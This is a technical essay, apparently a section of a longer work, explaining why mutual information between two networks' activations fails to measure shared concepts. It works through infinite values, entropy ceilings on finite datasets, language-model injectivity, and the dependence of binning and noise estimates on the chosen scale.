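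The condition is easy to meet. Suppose the networks are smooth and have generic weights, meaning any weights outside a set of zero volume. Suppose also that the compared layers have p and q neurons, with no narrower layer before them, and that the input has dimension n. Then r_A is the smaller of p and n, r_B is the smaller of q and n, and r is the smaller of p + q and n. So r < r_A + r_B exactly when p + q > n, and the value is infinite whenever the combined width exceeds the input's dimension. (If an earlier layer is narrower, its width replaces p or q.) MNIST images have 784 pixels, so two layers of 512 neurons each, with a combined width of 1,024, meet the condition. Untrained networks with random weights get the same infinite value as trained ones.

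### Three small examples

Let x1, x2 and x3 be independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution. In the first example, each network has one neuron:

f = x1, g = x1 + εx2.

For small ε, these are nearly the same feature. The squared correlation is 1/(1 + ε²), and substituting it into the formula for normal variables, −½ ln(1 − ρ²), gives

I(Z_A;Z_B) = ½ ln(1 + 1/ε²) nats.

At ε = 0.01, the mutual information is about 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits. It is finite, as derived above, because the stacked rank of 2 equals the sum of the individual ranks, 1 and 1. But each tenfold reduction in ε adds about 3.3 bits, even though at ε = 0.01 the correlation is already 0.99995 and the networks are the same for most practical purposes.

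In the second example, each network has a main feature and a faint trace of a nuisance variable, such as the overall brightness of a picture:

f = (x1, δx3), g = (x2, δx3).

The main features x1 and x2 are independent, so at δ = 0 the networks share nothing and their mutual information is 0. For every δ > 0, each network has rank 2 and the stacked rank is 3, which is less than 4, so the mutual information is infinite. This holds even at δ = 0.01, where the nuisance accounts for about 0.01% of the variance in each network's activations. The pair of nearly identical networks with ε = 0.01 scores only 6.6 bits, though a test of shared concepts should score that pair higher.

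The size of the nuisance does not affect the mutual information, as long as it is not zero. Dividing the second neuron's activation by δ is an invertible recoding, so the value at δ = 10⁻⁹ equals the value at δ = 1. At δ = 0 the recoding is impossible, and the value drops from infinity to zero.

Still, the two networks in that example do both determine something, namely x3, even if it is of no interest. An infinite value does not guarantee even this much. Take

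f = (x1, x2), g = (x3, x1 + x2x3).

Writing A's two activations as u1 and u2 and B's as v1 and v2, every pair that occurs satisfies v2 = u1 + u2v1. Independent draws satisfy this equation with probability zero, so the mutual information is infinite. Now suppose that some property C could be computed exactly from either network's activations. With x3 held at 0, B's activations vary only with x1, so C can depend only on x1. With x3 held at 1, they vary only with x1 + x2, so C can depend only on that sum. Since C is also a function of x1 and x2 alone, it has to be the same function in both cases, and only a constant meets both requirements. (The argument works equally well for almost any other two values of x3.)

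The activations in this example are related, since x1 has a correlation of 0.71 with x1 + x2x3, but there is no property that both networks determine exactly. So infinite mutual information, the highest possible value, does not imply shared concepts, even if decoders can be arbitrarily complex.

One possible fix is to measure how fast the mutual information grows instead of its limit. If both networks' activations are divided into cells of side Δ, the mutual information between the cells grows roughly like (r_A + r_B − r) log₂(1/Δ) as Δ shrinks. The coefficient r_A + r_B − r is finite and counts the directions in input space to which both networks are sensitive. In the second example, however, the coefficient is 1 for any δ above zero, so the faint nuisance counts as much as a major concept would. For two generic layers that are both at least as wide as the input, the coefficient is n, whatever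 the networks have learned.

### Large images

The width condition is harder to meet for large images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, while two layers of 2,048 neurons have a combined width of only 4,096. If the images filled the whole pixel space, the mutual information between two such layers would normally be finite.

Natural images do not fill the input space evenly. Mikulasch and Zenke rely on an estimate that these images vary in only a few tens of independent ways. If the images lay exactly on a smooth surface with that many dimensions, the derivation would apply with the surface's dimension in place of n, and the value would again be infinite. Real photographs also contain sensor noise, which spreads them slightly off any such surface and may make the value finite. In that case, the noise acts like εx2 in the first example, and fainter noise gives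 a higher score. A less noisy camera could therefore raise the mutual information between two networks even if neither network changed.

### When the value is finite

The value is also finite in several cases besides narrow layers. If network A keeps one part of the input and network B keeps another part that is independent of it, their mutual information is zero. The separation has to be exact, as the second example showed. If the two parts are dependent but have no exact relation between them, the value is usually finite and above zero.

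Mutual information can also be finite when the networks receive different views. If network A receives X and network B receives X′, then I(Z_A;Z_B) ≤ I(X;X′), so I(Z_A;Z_B) is finite whenever I(X;X′) is. I(X;X′) could be finite for two photographs of the same scene, each with its own sensor noise, but it is infinite for two overlapping crops of one photograph because they have some pixels exactly in common. The usual comparison gives both networks the same input, so this exception does not apply.

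Intrinsic noise in a network can also make the value finite. Amjad and Geiger state that noise with a probability density is enough to make I(X;Z) finite, while Geiger says more cautiously in a later review that it "may be finite" in stochastic networks. Gaussian noise is sufficient if the activations have finite variance. Only one of the networks needs to be noisy, because if B's noise is independent of A, then I(Z_A;Z_B) ≤ I(X;Z_B), which is finite. The value then depends on the amount of noise.

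Randomness does not always make the mutual information finite. Dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons, has only a finite number of possible patterns of switched-off neurons, and the network is deterministic once the pattern is fixed. Knowing the pattern changes the mutual information by at most the pattern's entropy, just as knowing the region did for ReLU networks. So if two networks have infinite mutual information without dropout, they still have it with dropout, as long as there is some chance that no neuron is switched off.

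Mutual information is finite if either network's output takes finitely many values, because it cannot exceed the entropy of that output. Geiger's examples are the class that a classifier predicts and networks with binary or ternary activations. A layer of 50 binary neurons has at most 50 bits of entropy. The exception does not cover the class probabilities from which a classifier picks its label, because those are continuous. Finite datasets and finite numerical precision also make activations discrete, but mutual information then tends to stay at the entropy of the inputs.

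## Finite datasets and text: why the value equals the entropy of the inputs

Researchers compare two networks on finitely many inputs, so they never measure an infinite mutual information. An exact calculation would usually give the entropy of the inputs, which is the same for nearly every pair of networks.

Suppose X has separate, countable values, such as the pictures in a dataset, and finite entropy. If both networks are injective on those values, so that neither gives two different inputs the same activations, then Z_A and Z_B are both invertible recodings of X. Invertible recoding leaves mutual information unchanged, so

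I(Z_A;Z_B) = I(X;X) = H(X).

The entropy of n equally likely inputs is log₂ n bits. Any two injective networks given the same 60,000 distinct pictures therefore have a mutual information of 15.9 bits. Doubling the number of distinct pictures adds exactly 1 bit, but replacing either network with another injective one doesn't change the value.

Small losses of information make little difference. Let a = H(X|Z_A) be the uncertainty about the input that remains for someone who knows A's activations, and let b be the same quantity for B. Both activation vectors are functions of X, so their joint entropy is at most H(X), and therefore

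H(X) − a − b ≤ I(Z_A;Z_B) ≤ H(X) − max(a, b).

If each network loses 0.1 bits, the value lies within 0.2 bits of H(X). The upper bound also shows that the value equals H(X) only if both networks are injective.

On a finite dataset, a single untrained neuron is usually enough to give every input a different output. A neuron with weights w gives two inputs x and x′ the same weighted sum only if w·(x − x′) = 0. The weights that satisfy this equation form a flat slice with zero volume in the space of possible weights. A dataset of n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and that many slices together still have zero volume. So a neuron with weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely gives every input a different sum, and a strictly increasing activation function keeps them different. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, describe the same outcome for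 whole networks with invertible activation functions, including after a fixed number of training steps.

The value on a dataset can therefore be high even when the networks have nothing in common. The two networks that output independent coordinates of a continuous input have zero mutual information over the full distribution. But if someone draws 1,024 inputs and treats them as the whole distribution, almost surely no two share a value in either coordinate. Each activation then identifies its row in the table, so the mutual information is 10 bits, all of which come from showing both networks the same inputs.

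### Language models

An image dataset is discrete because it is a finite sample. Text is discrete even before sampling, because a language model reads a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, up to some maximum length, and there are only finitely many such sequences. It is less obvious that language models are injective, because their layers normalise vectors, which maps many different vectors to the same one, and their attention steps mix information from many positions.

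Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the complete map from prompts to activations is almost surely injective anyway. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, in which each position can draw only on the text up to that point. It makes three main assumptions:

- Every component is real-analytic, which means that near each point a convergent power series gives its value. Common smooth activation functions such as GELU and tanh qualify.
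- The initial weights come from a probability distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The steps may use the full dataset or any choice of batches.

Under these assumptions, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token.

The proof starts with two fixed prompts, s and s′. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token activations when the model has weights θ. The model is built from analytic functions, so h is an analytic function of the weights and must be either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts differ in their last token, the chosen weights make each final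 activation the sum of a vector for that token and a vector for its position. If the prompts differ earlier, the weights make one attention head copy the first differing token to the last position. So almost no weights give s and s′ the same last-token activation, and because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, almost no weights do so for any pair.

After any finite number of training steps, the probability that the weights lie in that exceptional set is still zero. Each gradient step is an analytic map on the space of weights and is locally invertible outside a set of zero volume, so it cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. The weights therefore still have a probability density after each step, so they have zero probability of lying in any set of zero volume.

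Real training departs from these assumptions. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but notes that it does not cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates. Direct searches for collisions are therefore important evidence about the models people use.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran such searches on GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token activations of about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations.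 They compared the results, by their count more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

A commentary with the same title as the paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, calls these searches a "sanity check" because they cover a tiny part of the space of prompts and use a somewhat arbitrary threshold. It also argues that the theorem should not be very surprising. The inputs are discrete and the outputs lie in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions, so it would be stranger if different prompts landed on exactly the same point. Both comments seem right, but the limited coverage hardly matters for comparing networks, because any comparison also uses a limited set of prompts and the networks only have to be injective on that set.

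The theorem concerns one model at a time, but combined with the formula above, it implies that every pair of language models that satisfy its assumptions has the same mutual information on the same prompts. This also requires that each model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, never turns two different prompts into the same sequence. With 100,000 different, equally likely prompts, the value is 16.6 bits both for GPT-2 and Llama and for GPT-2 and an untrained copy with random weights, which has learned no concepts. The value is the same whichever layers are compared.

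### How hard it is to recover a prompt

If activations determine the prompt, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm for this, called SIPIT. It works one token at a time, trying candidates for the next token until one reproduces the activations at that position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, it needs at most T × V trials, and it uses gradients to try likely candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

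Recovery is harder for methods that search differently. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, adjusted a continuous vector until it reproduced GPT-2's activations, then looked for the nearest real tokens. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps. Most failures involved common function words, whose vectors lie close to many others. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was at least 27 times faster per token. Exact recovery is therefore practical for short prompts and a small model.

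Both methods require the activations at every position. The theorem shows that the activations at the last position alone determine the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from them to future work. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, far too many to try one by one. As with encrypted activations, mutual information doesn't measure how hard the input is to recover.

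*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) separates these senses of invertibility. Transformers are invertible when their inputs are restricted to actual language, but not as maps on arbitrary vectors. For practical purposes, the paper counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a working inversion function. Even then, the network's own later layers may be unable to use the information.

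*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) shows that activations can identify the prompt without being useful to the model. Bell took activations from the middle of several language models and kept only their components along 128 directions, chosen because the loss was especially sensitive to small changes along them. In Mistral-7B and two models with 14 billion parameters, this changed the next-token probabilities by 5 to 10 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, enough to wreck the predictions. But the typical distance from one prompt's activations to its nearest neighbour's shrank only to about √(128/d) of its original size, where d is the width of the layer, or about 18% for a width of 4,096.

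Most prompts would therefore still have had distinct activations, and mutual information with another network would probably have changed little, even though the later layers could no longer make good predictions. In the larger models, Bell estimated the 128 directions from only 200 examples, and the directions varied from sample to sample. This instability matters less here than it would for a claim about what those particular directions mean, because the distances shrank by about as much as expected for 128 directions chosen at random.

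### A trial with five-bit inputs

One team tried a version of the mutual information test on very small networks. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had set teams in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment research, a problem that included working out when two settings of a network's weights "use the same representation". The team reasoned that if an invertible map connects two layers, their mutual information should be as large as their total information. It scored each pair of layers by

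I(Z_A;Z_B) / H(Z_A,Z_B),

where the denominator is the joint entropy of the two layers. The ratio is 1 when each layer's activations determine the other's. To compare two networks, the team averaged this ratio over every pairing of a layer from one with a layer from the other.

The inputs were sequences of 5 bits. The team trained 20 networks to return the first bit, and another 20 to return a random bit assigned once to each sequence. It treated two activation vectors as identical if their entries differed by no more than 10⁻⁵ on average. The team expected the random-label networks to resemble one another more than the first-bit networks did, because they would all have to memorise the same table, while there are many ways to compute the first bit.

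The plots were inconclusive. The lowest values of mutual information between final layers seemed slightly higher for the random-label networks, but the plots for those networks were also messier. The team took the results as evidence against its theory, and perhaps as stronger evidence that the experiment was badly designed. One member later said that choices such as the cut-off for zero loss were fairly arbitrary and might have mattered a lot.

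Much of the difficulty comes from the ceiling on mutual information. With 32 equally likely five-bit inputs, no pair of layers could score more than 5 bits. Any two injective layers would score exactly 5 bits and have a ratio of 1, even if one came from a first-bit network and the other from a random-label network. A score could fall below 5 bits only if a layer gave several inputs the same activations, to within the tolerance. For example, a layer that kept only the first bit would have a ratio of 1/5 with any injective layer.

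So the plots mainly showed how much information the layers discarded. A first-bit network can discard four of its five input bits straight away, while a random-label network needs more of them until it has looked up the label. This would explain the slightly higher minimum for random labels. The networks that had to memorise would then have scored higher because they kept more detail, which is little evidence of shared concepts.

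The team also noticed that a network did not get the highest score when compared with itself. Suppose a network has three layers, the first two injective and the third keeping only 1 bit. Compared with itself, it has five pairings with a ratio of 1 and four with 1/5, averaging 0.64. Compared with a network whose three layers are all injective, it has six pairings with a ratio of 1 and three with 1/5, averaging 0.73. Comparing only corresponding layers would fix this problem, but any two networks with injective layers would still get a perfect score.

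### Finite precision, ReLU and lossy layers

Real networks lose some information. Computers store activations with limited precision, ReLU discards negative sums, and an image classifier's final answer leaves out most of what was in the image. One could therefore argue that mutual information is constant only in idealised networks, and that its values would be more informative in real ones.

Lorenzen and colleagues tested how much information such networks lose by making the whole network discrete. During training, they rounded each activation to one of 2^k levels before passing it to the next layer. Since the network actually computed with these rounded values, the researchers could calculate the mutual information between the input and each layer exactly. (Other researchers round activations only when they measure them, which makes the result depend on the choice of bins.)

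Their first dataset consisted of all 4,096 sequences of 12 bits, with yes/no labels, so mutual information with the input could not exceed 12 bits. With 8-bit activations, its values were informative only in the last two layers of a tanh network and stayed almost constant in the earlier layers throughout training. A ReLU network lost some information in every layer. At 32 bits, both networks lost almost no information between layers. At 4 bits, the layers were easier to tell apart, but the networks fitted the data less well.

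On MNIST, the second dataset, Lorenzen and colleagues got informative values from a network that narrowed to a layer of two neurons. Two neurons with 8 bits each have 65,536 possible states, fewer than the 70,000 images in MNIST, so this layer could not have been injective. The narrow layer also limited the network to about 90% accuracy. Networks without such a layer reached about 95% or more, and their hidden layers had almost constant, maximal mutual information with the input even at 8 bits, including in a network with only ten neurons in each hidden layer. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that exact mutual information is of limited use for analysing deep networks.

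These experiments measured the information between one network and its input, but the result extends to pairs of networks by the bounds given earlier. If two networks each lose little information about the input, the mutual information between them must be close to H(X).

Width also explains why ReLU often loses so little. Consider a first layer with random continuous weights. A neuron that is active for at least one of two different inputs gives them the same activation only if their weighted sums are exactly equal, which has probability zero. The layer therefore merges two inputs only if both turn off every neuron. If each neuron is equally likely to be on or off for a given input, independently of the others, the chance that the input turns off every neuron is about 1 in 1,000 with ten neurons and about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴ with 512. Training can change these odds, especially if it leaves many neurons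 permanently off. Models with ReLU or quantization may well be injective on any dataset of interest, although the theorem no longer guarantees it. The commentary on Nikolaou and colleagues therefore goes too far when it concludes that such models "will not be injective".

With finite precision, a language model cannot be injective over all long prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per position, which at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 combinations of values. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activation vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. But nearly all possible prompts of that length are gibberish, and 16.6 bits are enough to give each prompt in a dataset of 100,000 its own activation vector.

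Searches at reduced precision are consistent with this. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after reducing the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits. Von Strauss ran a harsher test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by rounding the activations, and found no collisions at the original 16 bits or at 8 bits, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Even those collisions would reduce the mutual information only slightly, because each pair removes at most 2/n bits from the entropy of n prompts. With 100,000 prompts, the total loss would be at most about 0.034 bits out of 16.6.

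Von Strauss also gives a condition that guarantees rounding won't merge any two prompts. Rounding to multiples of δ moves each of the d activations by at most δ/2, so it moves the whole vector by at most √d·δ/2. The condition is that this bound is less than half the distance between the two closest prompts. The closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart, so steps smaller than about 0.0097 would keep them distinct. Larger steps may also keep them distinct, since the condition assumes the worst case.

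Real losses are more likely in output layers, though it depends on which output. In Lorenzen and colleagues' experiments on the 12-bit inputs, the layer of class probabilities lost information during training with both activation functions, as one would expect if the probabilities moved towards 0 or 1 and rounding then merged them. Without rounding, even the probabilities may identify the input. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity theorem from a language model's activations to its next-token probabilities. The final step that produces these probabilities is not invertible in general, but two different prompts almost surely have different probabilities. Information is certainly lost when the output is reduced to a single word or class, because many prompts can lead to the answer "yes", and a choice among ten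 classes carries at most 3.3 bits.

Mutual information can therefore vary between networks that have very narrow layers, coarsely rounded activations or discrete answers. But discarding information lowers the score even if what remains is exactly the concept the networks share. Suppose two classifiers assign each of 60,000 pictures to one of ten equally common classes and agree on every picture. The mutual information between their answers is 3.3 bits, while two untrained, injective networks score 15.9 bits on the same pictures.

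## Noise and binning: finite values that depend on a chosen scale

Exact mutual information between deterministic networks is usually infinite for continuous inputs, and on a finite dataset it usually equals the entropy of the inputs. To get a value that varies, researchers therefore blur small differences between activations, either by dividing each neuron's range into bins and keeping only the bin numbers, or by adding random noise to every activation. Both methods can give finite values that differ between networks, but those values depend on the bin width or noise level the researchers choose.

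### The same signal in two noisy networks

Suppose each network has one neuron, and both neurons carry the same signal S, which has a standard normal distribution. Without noise, their mutual information is infinite. Now give each neuron its own independent normal noise with standard deviation β:

Z_A = S + βN_A, Z_B = S + βN_B.

Each activation has variance 1 + β², and their covariance is 1 because they have only the signal in common. The correlation is therefore ρ = 1/(1 + β²), and the formula for normal variables gives

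I(Z_A;Z_B) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats.

| Noise β | Correlation ρ | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 1.96 | 2.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 4.26 | 6.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.999999 | 6.56 | 9.47 |

Once β is small, each tenfold reduction in β adds about 2.3 nats to the mutual information, which grows without limit. The networks carry the same signal in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from the noise.

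Multiplying both networks' activations by 10 before adding the noise has the same effect as dividing β by 10. At β = 0.1, this rescaling raises the mutual information from 1.96 to 4.26 nats, although each network still computes the same function if the next layer's weights are divided by 10. With binning, multiplying the activations by 10 is likewise equivalent to making the bins ten times narrower.

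Adding noise or binning therefore removes the invariance to recoding that exact mutual information has. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, rotating or shifting the activations still leaves the value unchanged. With binning, even these changes can alter the value. For example, activations of 0.4 and 0.6 both fall in the bin from 0 to 1, but adding 0.5 to each puts them in different bins. If the two are equally likely, the binned entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit.

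Adding noise corrects one of the worst results for continuous inputs. Without noise, two networks with unrelated main features have infinite mutual information if they share a nuisance variable 1% the size of those features, while two networks with nearly the same feature have only 4.6 nats. With noise of 0.1, the first pair has about 0.00005 nats and the second has 1.96, so the pair with similar features correctly ranks higher.

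Adding noise makes mutual information finite only because it hides small differences in activations, and those differences can still matter. Suppose both networks represent a fair coin flip as +0.001 or −0.001, and their next layers multiply it by 1,000. The networks share a concept with 1 bit of entropy, but with noise of 0.1 the measured mutual information is practically zero. So a low value no longer rules out sharing once noise is added, because the noise can hide a concept that later layers can read from the original activations.

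Neither binning nor adding noise, the remedy that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed, detects a tangled encoding when the scrambling leaves the patterns far apart. In the earlier three-bit example, where network B scrambled what network A stored plainly, all the activations are 0 or 1, so both networks place the eight pictures at the corners of a cube. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never carries a unit past the midpoint, five standard deviations away, so the mutual information stays extremely close to 3 bits. With two bins per unit, it is exactly 3 bits.

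### The compression dispute

A dispute about training made this dependence on scale widely known. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small tanh networks on all or some of the 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs, and divided each neuron's range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins. Averaged over 50 random starts, a layer's binned information about the label rose quickly at first. Its information about the input then fell slowly for most of training. They called this fall compression and believed it largely explained why deep networks do not overfit.

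Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that the compression pattern did not hold in general. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy recount that the same network with ReLU instead of tanh classified about as well, but its ReLU layers showed no compression. A tanh network trained on only 30% of the data compressed even though it overfitted badly.

An updated version of the paper also reports compression when each training step uses the full dataset, so the randomness of small batches cannot be the cause of the compression. When only part of the input was relevant to the task, the hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part even though their total information about the input could keep rising. Total mutual information can therefore rise while information about the part of the input that a researcher cares about falls.

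In the tanh networks, exact mutual information stays at 12 bits for almost any weights, so it could not have fallen. According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, Saxe and colleagues knew about this problem but kept the binning so that their results would be comparable with the original ones.

Goldfeld and colleagues measured mutual information in the original tanh network using several bin sizes. Coarser bins gave widely different curves. As the bins shrank, the curves converged to ln(2¹²), about 8.3 nats, which is the entropy of the inputs. With bins 0.0001 wide, all five hidden layers stayed near that value for almost all of training. The network itself has no bins, so its properties don't determine which curve is correct.

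### What the blurred values measure

If the exact mutual information stayed constant, something else must explain why the binned value fell. To find out what, Goldfeld and colleagues studied networks with Gaussian noise added to every hidden neuron, where mutual information with the input is finite and depends on the weights. They concluded that this mutual information falls when the activations for different inputs cluster tightly.

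Whether a neuron appears to compress its input can depend on the noise level. A simple example is one tanh neuron with four possible inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. At first the weight is zero, so all four activations coincide and the mutual information is zero. As the weight grows, the activations move apart and the mutual information rises. The three activations from the same class then reach the flat end of tanh and merge, one after another. With noise of 0.01, the mutual information falls at each merger, which looks like compression. With much larger noise, those three activations are never distinguishable, so the mutual information only rises.

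The original tanh network, retrained with noise of 0.005, behaved similarly. Its mutual information rose as the activations spread out and fell as inputs from the same class clustered together. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal. Tight clusters no longer formed and the mutual information barely fell, although test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. The binned entropy of the activations differed in value from the mutual information but followed the same trends. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had been tracking clustering.

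Mutual information was hard to estimate even in these small noisy networks. Because the distribution of the noise was known, Goldfeld and colleagues could treat the noisy activations as a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each clean activation. Even so, by their bound, guaranteeing an error of at most about 0.8 nats required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, having found that adding more did not change the results. Weaker noise requires more samples, so they sometimes chose the noise scale β partly for convenience, setting it above the level that was best for the network's performance.

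If two classifiers both group images of digits into ten tight clusters, one for each digit, then a blur wider than the clusters but narrower than the gaps between them gives a mutual information of about log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. This is a sensible value for networks that share the concept of digit identity. But a finer blur would separate images within each cluster and raise the value, and a coarser one would merge the clusters and lower it. Choosing the right blur therefore requires already knowing which clusters matter.

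Wide layers may have no suitable bin size. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST and gave each neuron only two bins, one for negative activations and one for positive. On 10,000 images, the binned entropy stayed near ln(10,000), or 9.21 nats, in every layer throughout training. One of those layers has 128 neurons and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, so nearly every image can have its own. The binned mutual information between two such networks would therefore be close to 9.21 nats whatever they had in common. In the later layers, distances between images showed clustering by digit, but the binned entropy of whole layers did not reflect it.

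Geiger found the same geometric influence across much of the literature. Kernel density estimators place a smooth bump on each data point, and the bump's width acts like the noise level. Enlarging the bins or bumps has the same effect as shrinking the activations by the same factor. Geiger concluded that values from different estimators are not comparable, even when the plots have the same axis labels.

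In one study that Geiger reviewed, kernel estimates of how much information the final layers of three classifiers carried about the digit levelled off at about 1, 2 and 3 bits. Each classifier reportedly had an accuracy above 95%. That accuracy on ten equally common digits requires about 2.9 bits, so at least two of the estimates were much too low. Geiger suggests the assumed noise may have been too strong. Judged by these estimates, the networks differed greatly in how much they represented about the digits, although all three could identify them well.

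Mutual information values computed with noise or binning can also violate the data processing inequality. Geiger describes a network in which a layer of two neurons feeds a layer of twelve. The binned information about the input was higher in the twelve-neuron layer because that layer had more bins to spread the inputs over. A score between two networks could rise for the same reason.

Saxe and colleagues themselves acknowledged, in a passage that Geiger quotes, that different architectures may no longer be comparable "in a common currency of mutual information" after noise is added. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) presents as background the general point that finite values for deterministic networks usually require an extra choice, such as bins or injected noise.

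### Adapting the scale to each network

One option is to choose the scale based on the activations. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, observed that the largest activations in a ReLU network can differ by two orders of magnitude between layers and stages of training. If one range of bins covers them all, every activation in some layers may fall into the lowest bin.

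Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for each layer at each stage of training so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. They also tried noise that grew with the layer's largest activation. Both adaptive methods revealed compression in a ReLU network that had shown almost none with fixed bins or fixed noise. Other random initializations of the same network gave different patterns, and the average over 50 initializations showed no clear compression.

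Adaptive bins remove the dependence on a layer's overall scale because their boundaries move with the activations. The researcher still has to choose how many bins to use, and Geiger considers the results particularly hard to interpret because the bins are narrowest where activations are most crowded. The adaptive noise only reduces the dependence on scale. Chelombiev and colleagues describe its variance as proportional to the largest activation, so its standard deviation grows with the square root of that activation. Multiplying a layer's activations by 100 would therefore multiply the noise by only 10, making the signal ten times stronger relative to the noise.

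A stricter method would rescale every neuron to unit variance before adding the noise. Nobody could then change the score by rescaling individual neurons, but a faint nuisance would count as much as a major feature. The two pairs of networks from earlier show the effect:

| Pair of networks | No noise | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.1 after rescaling each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same feature | 4.6 nats | 1.96 nats | 1.96 nats |
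| Unrelated features and a faint common nuisance | infinite | 0.00005 nats | 1.96 nats |

Rescaling makes the two pairs indistinguishable. Without rescaling, the score depends on a scaling that the next layer could undo. Whether to rescale depends on whether later layers use the small activations, which we can't determine from the activations alone.

### When the noise belongs to the system

The scale is less arbitrary when the system itself is noisy. A biological neuron responds differently when the same stimulus is repeated, and some artificial networks have noise built in. In these systems, mutual information measures a real limit on what anything receiving the activations could recover. A low value can then rule out a shared concept, because the later layers receive the same noisy activations that the researcher measures.

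Goldfeld and colleagues designed their noisy networks so that the noise is present during training and affects every later layer, instead of appearing only in the measurement. Weak noise did little harm to accuracy. Their convolutional MNIST networks made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with noise of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. With weak noise, the internal representations also resembled those of the noiseless network.

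Dropout is a more common source of randomness, but the usual binary kind does not make infinite mutual information finite. In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) call any finite estimate of such a network's information about its input "infinitely wrong". They prove that Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random factor centred on 1, makes the value finite under fairly mild conditions. In a small image classifier with Gaussian dropout, their noise-based estimate showed clear compression while a binned estimate did not. The binned estimate was therefore unreliable even though the true value was finite.

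Another advantage of multiplicative noise is that rescaling a neuron rescales its noise by the same factor. But the noise level also depends on the activation's zero point. Adding 100 to an activation near 1 makes its noise about a hundred times stronger, even though the next layer of a noiseless network could cancel the shift with its bias. Dropout is also normally turned off after training, which makes the networks deterministic again.

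Mutual information is finite without added noise or binning when a network's activations can only be on or off. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks with binary hidden layers and analysed the layers narrow enough for reliable estimates. In one network trained on MNIST, the mutual information ended slightly above log₂ 10, which suggests that the activations had mostly collapsed into ten patterns, one for each digit. Compression was frequent but not consistently associated with better generalisation.

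In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plot, the value is highest at the start of training, whereas binned values for real-valued networks tend to rise first. They suggest that small initial weights in real-valued networks produce small activations, which occupy only a few bins. If so, the low initial values mostly reflect the size of the activations.

In all these systems mutual information is a genuine property of the network, but comparing pairs of networks still requires a common scale. Suppose the noise in the earlier example of two neurons with the same signal is now part of the networks. If both neurons have noise of 0.1, their mutual information is 1.96 nats. If one has noise of 0.01 instead, it is 2.30 nats, and if both do, it is 4.26 nats. These values correctly measure how precisely one activation predicts the other, but the neurons share the same feature in all three cases.

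Using the same β for every network does not give them a common scale either, because a network's activations can grow, which makes the noise relatively smaller. ReLU activations can grow without limit, while tanh activations stay between −1 and 1. Goldfeld and colleagues saw this difference in their experiments, where ReLU activations spread out along the positive axis and offset the effect of clustering near zero.

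A more defensible scale would be the amount of noise each network can tolerate before its performance suffers, which would be somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2 for the MNIST networks. This scale would still depend on how much performance loss one chooses to accept. A single noise level also treats every direction in a layer alike, but later layers can depend far more on some directions than on others, as in Bell's language models. The same amount of noise could therefore be harmless along one direction and severely reduce performance along another.

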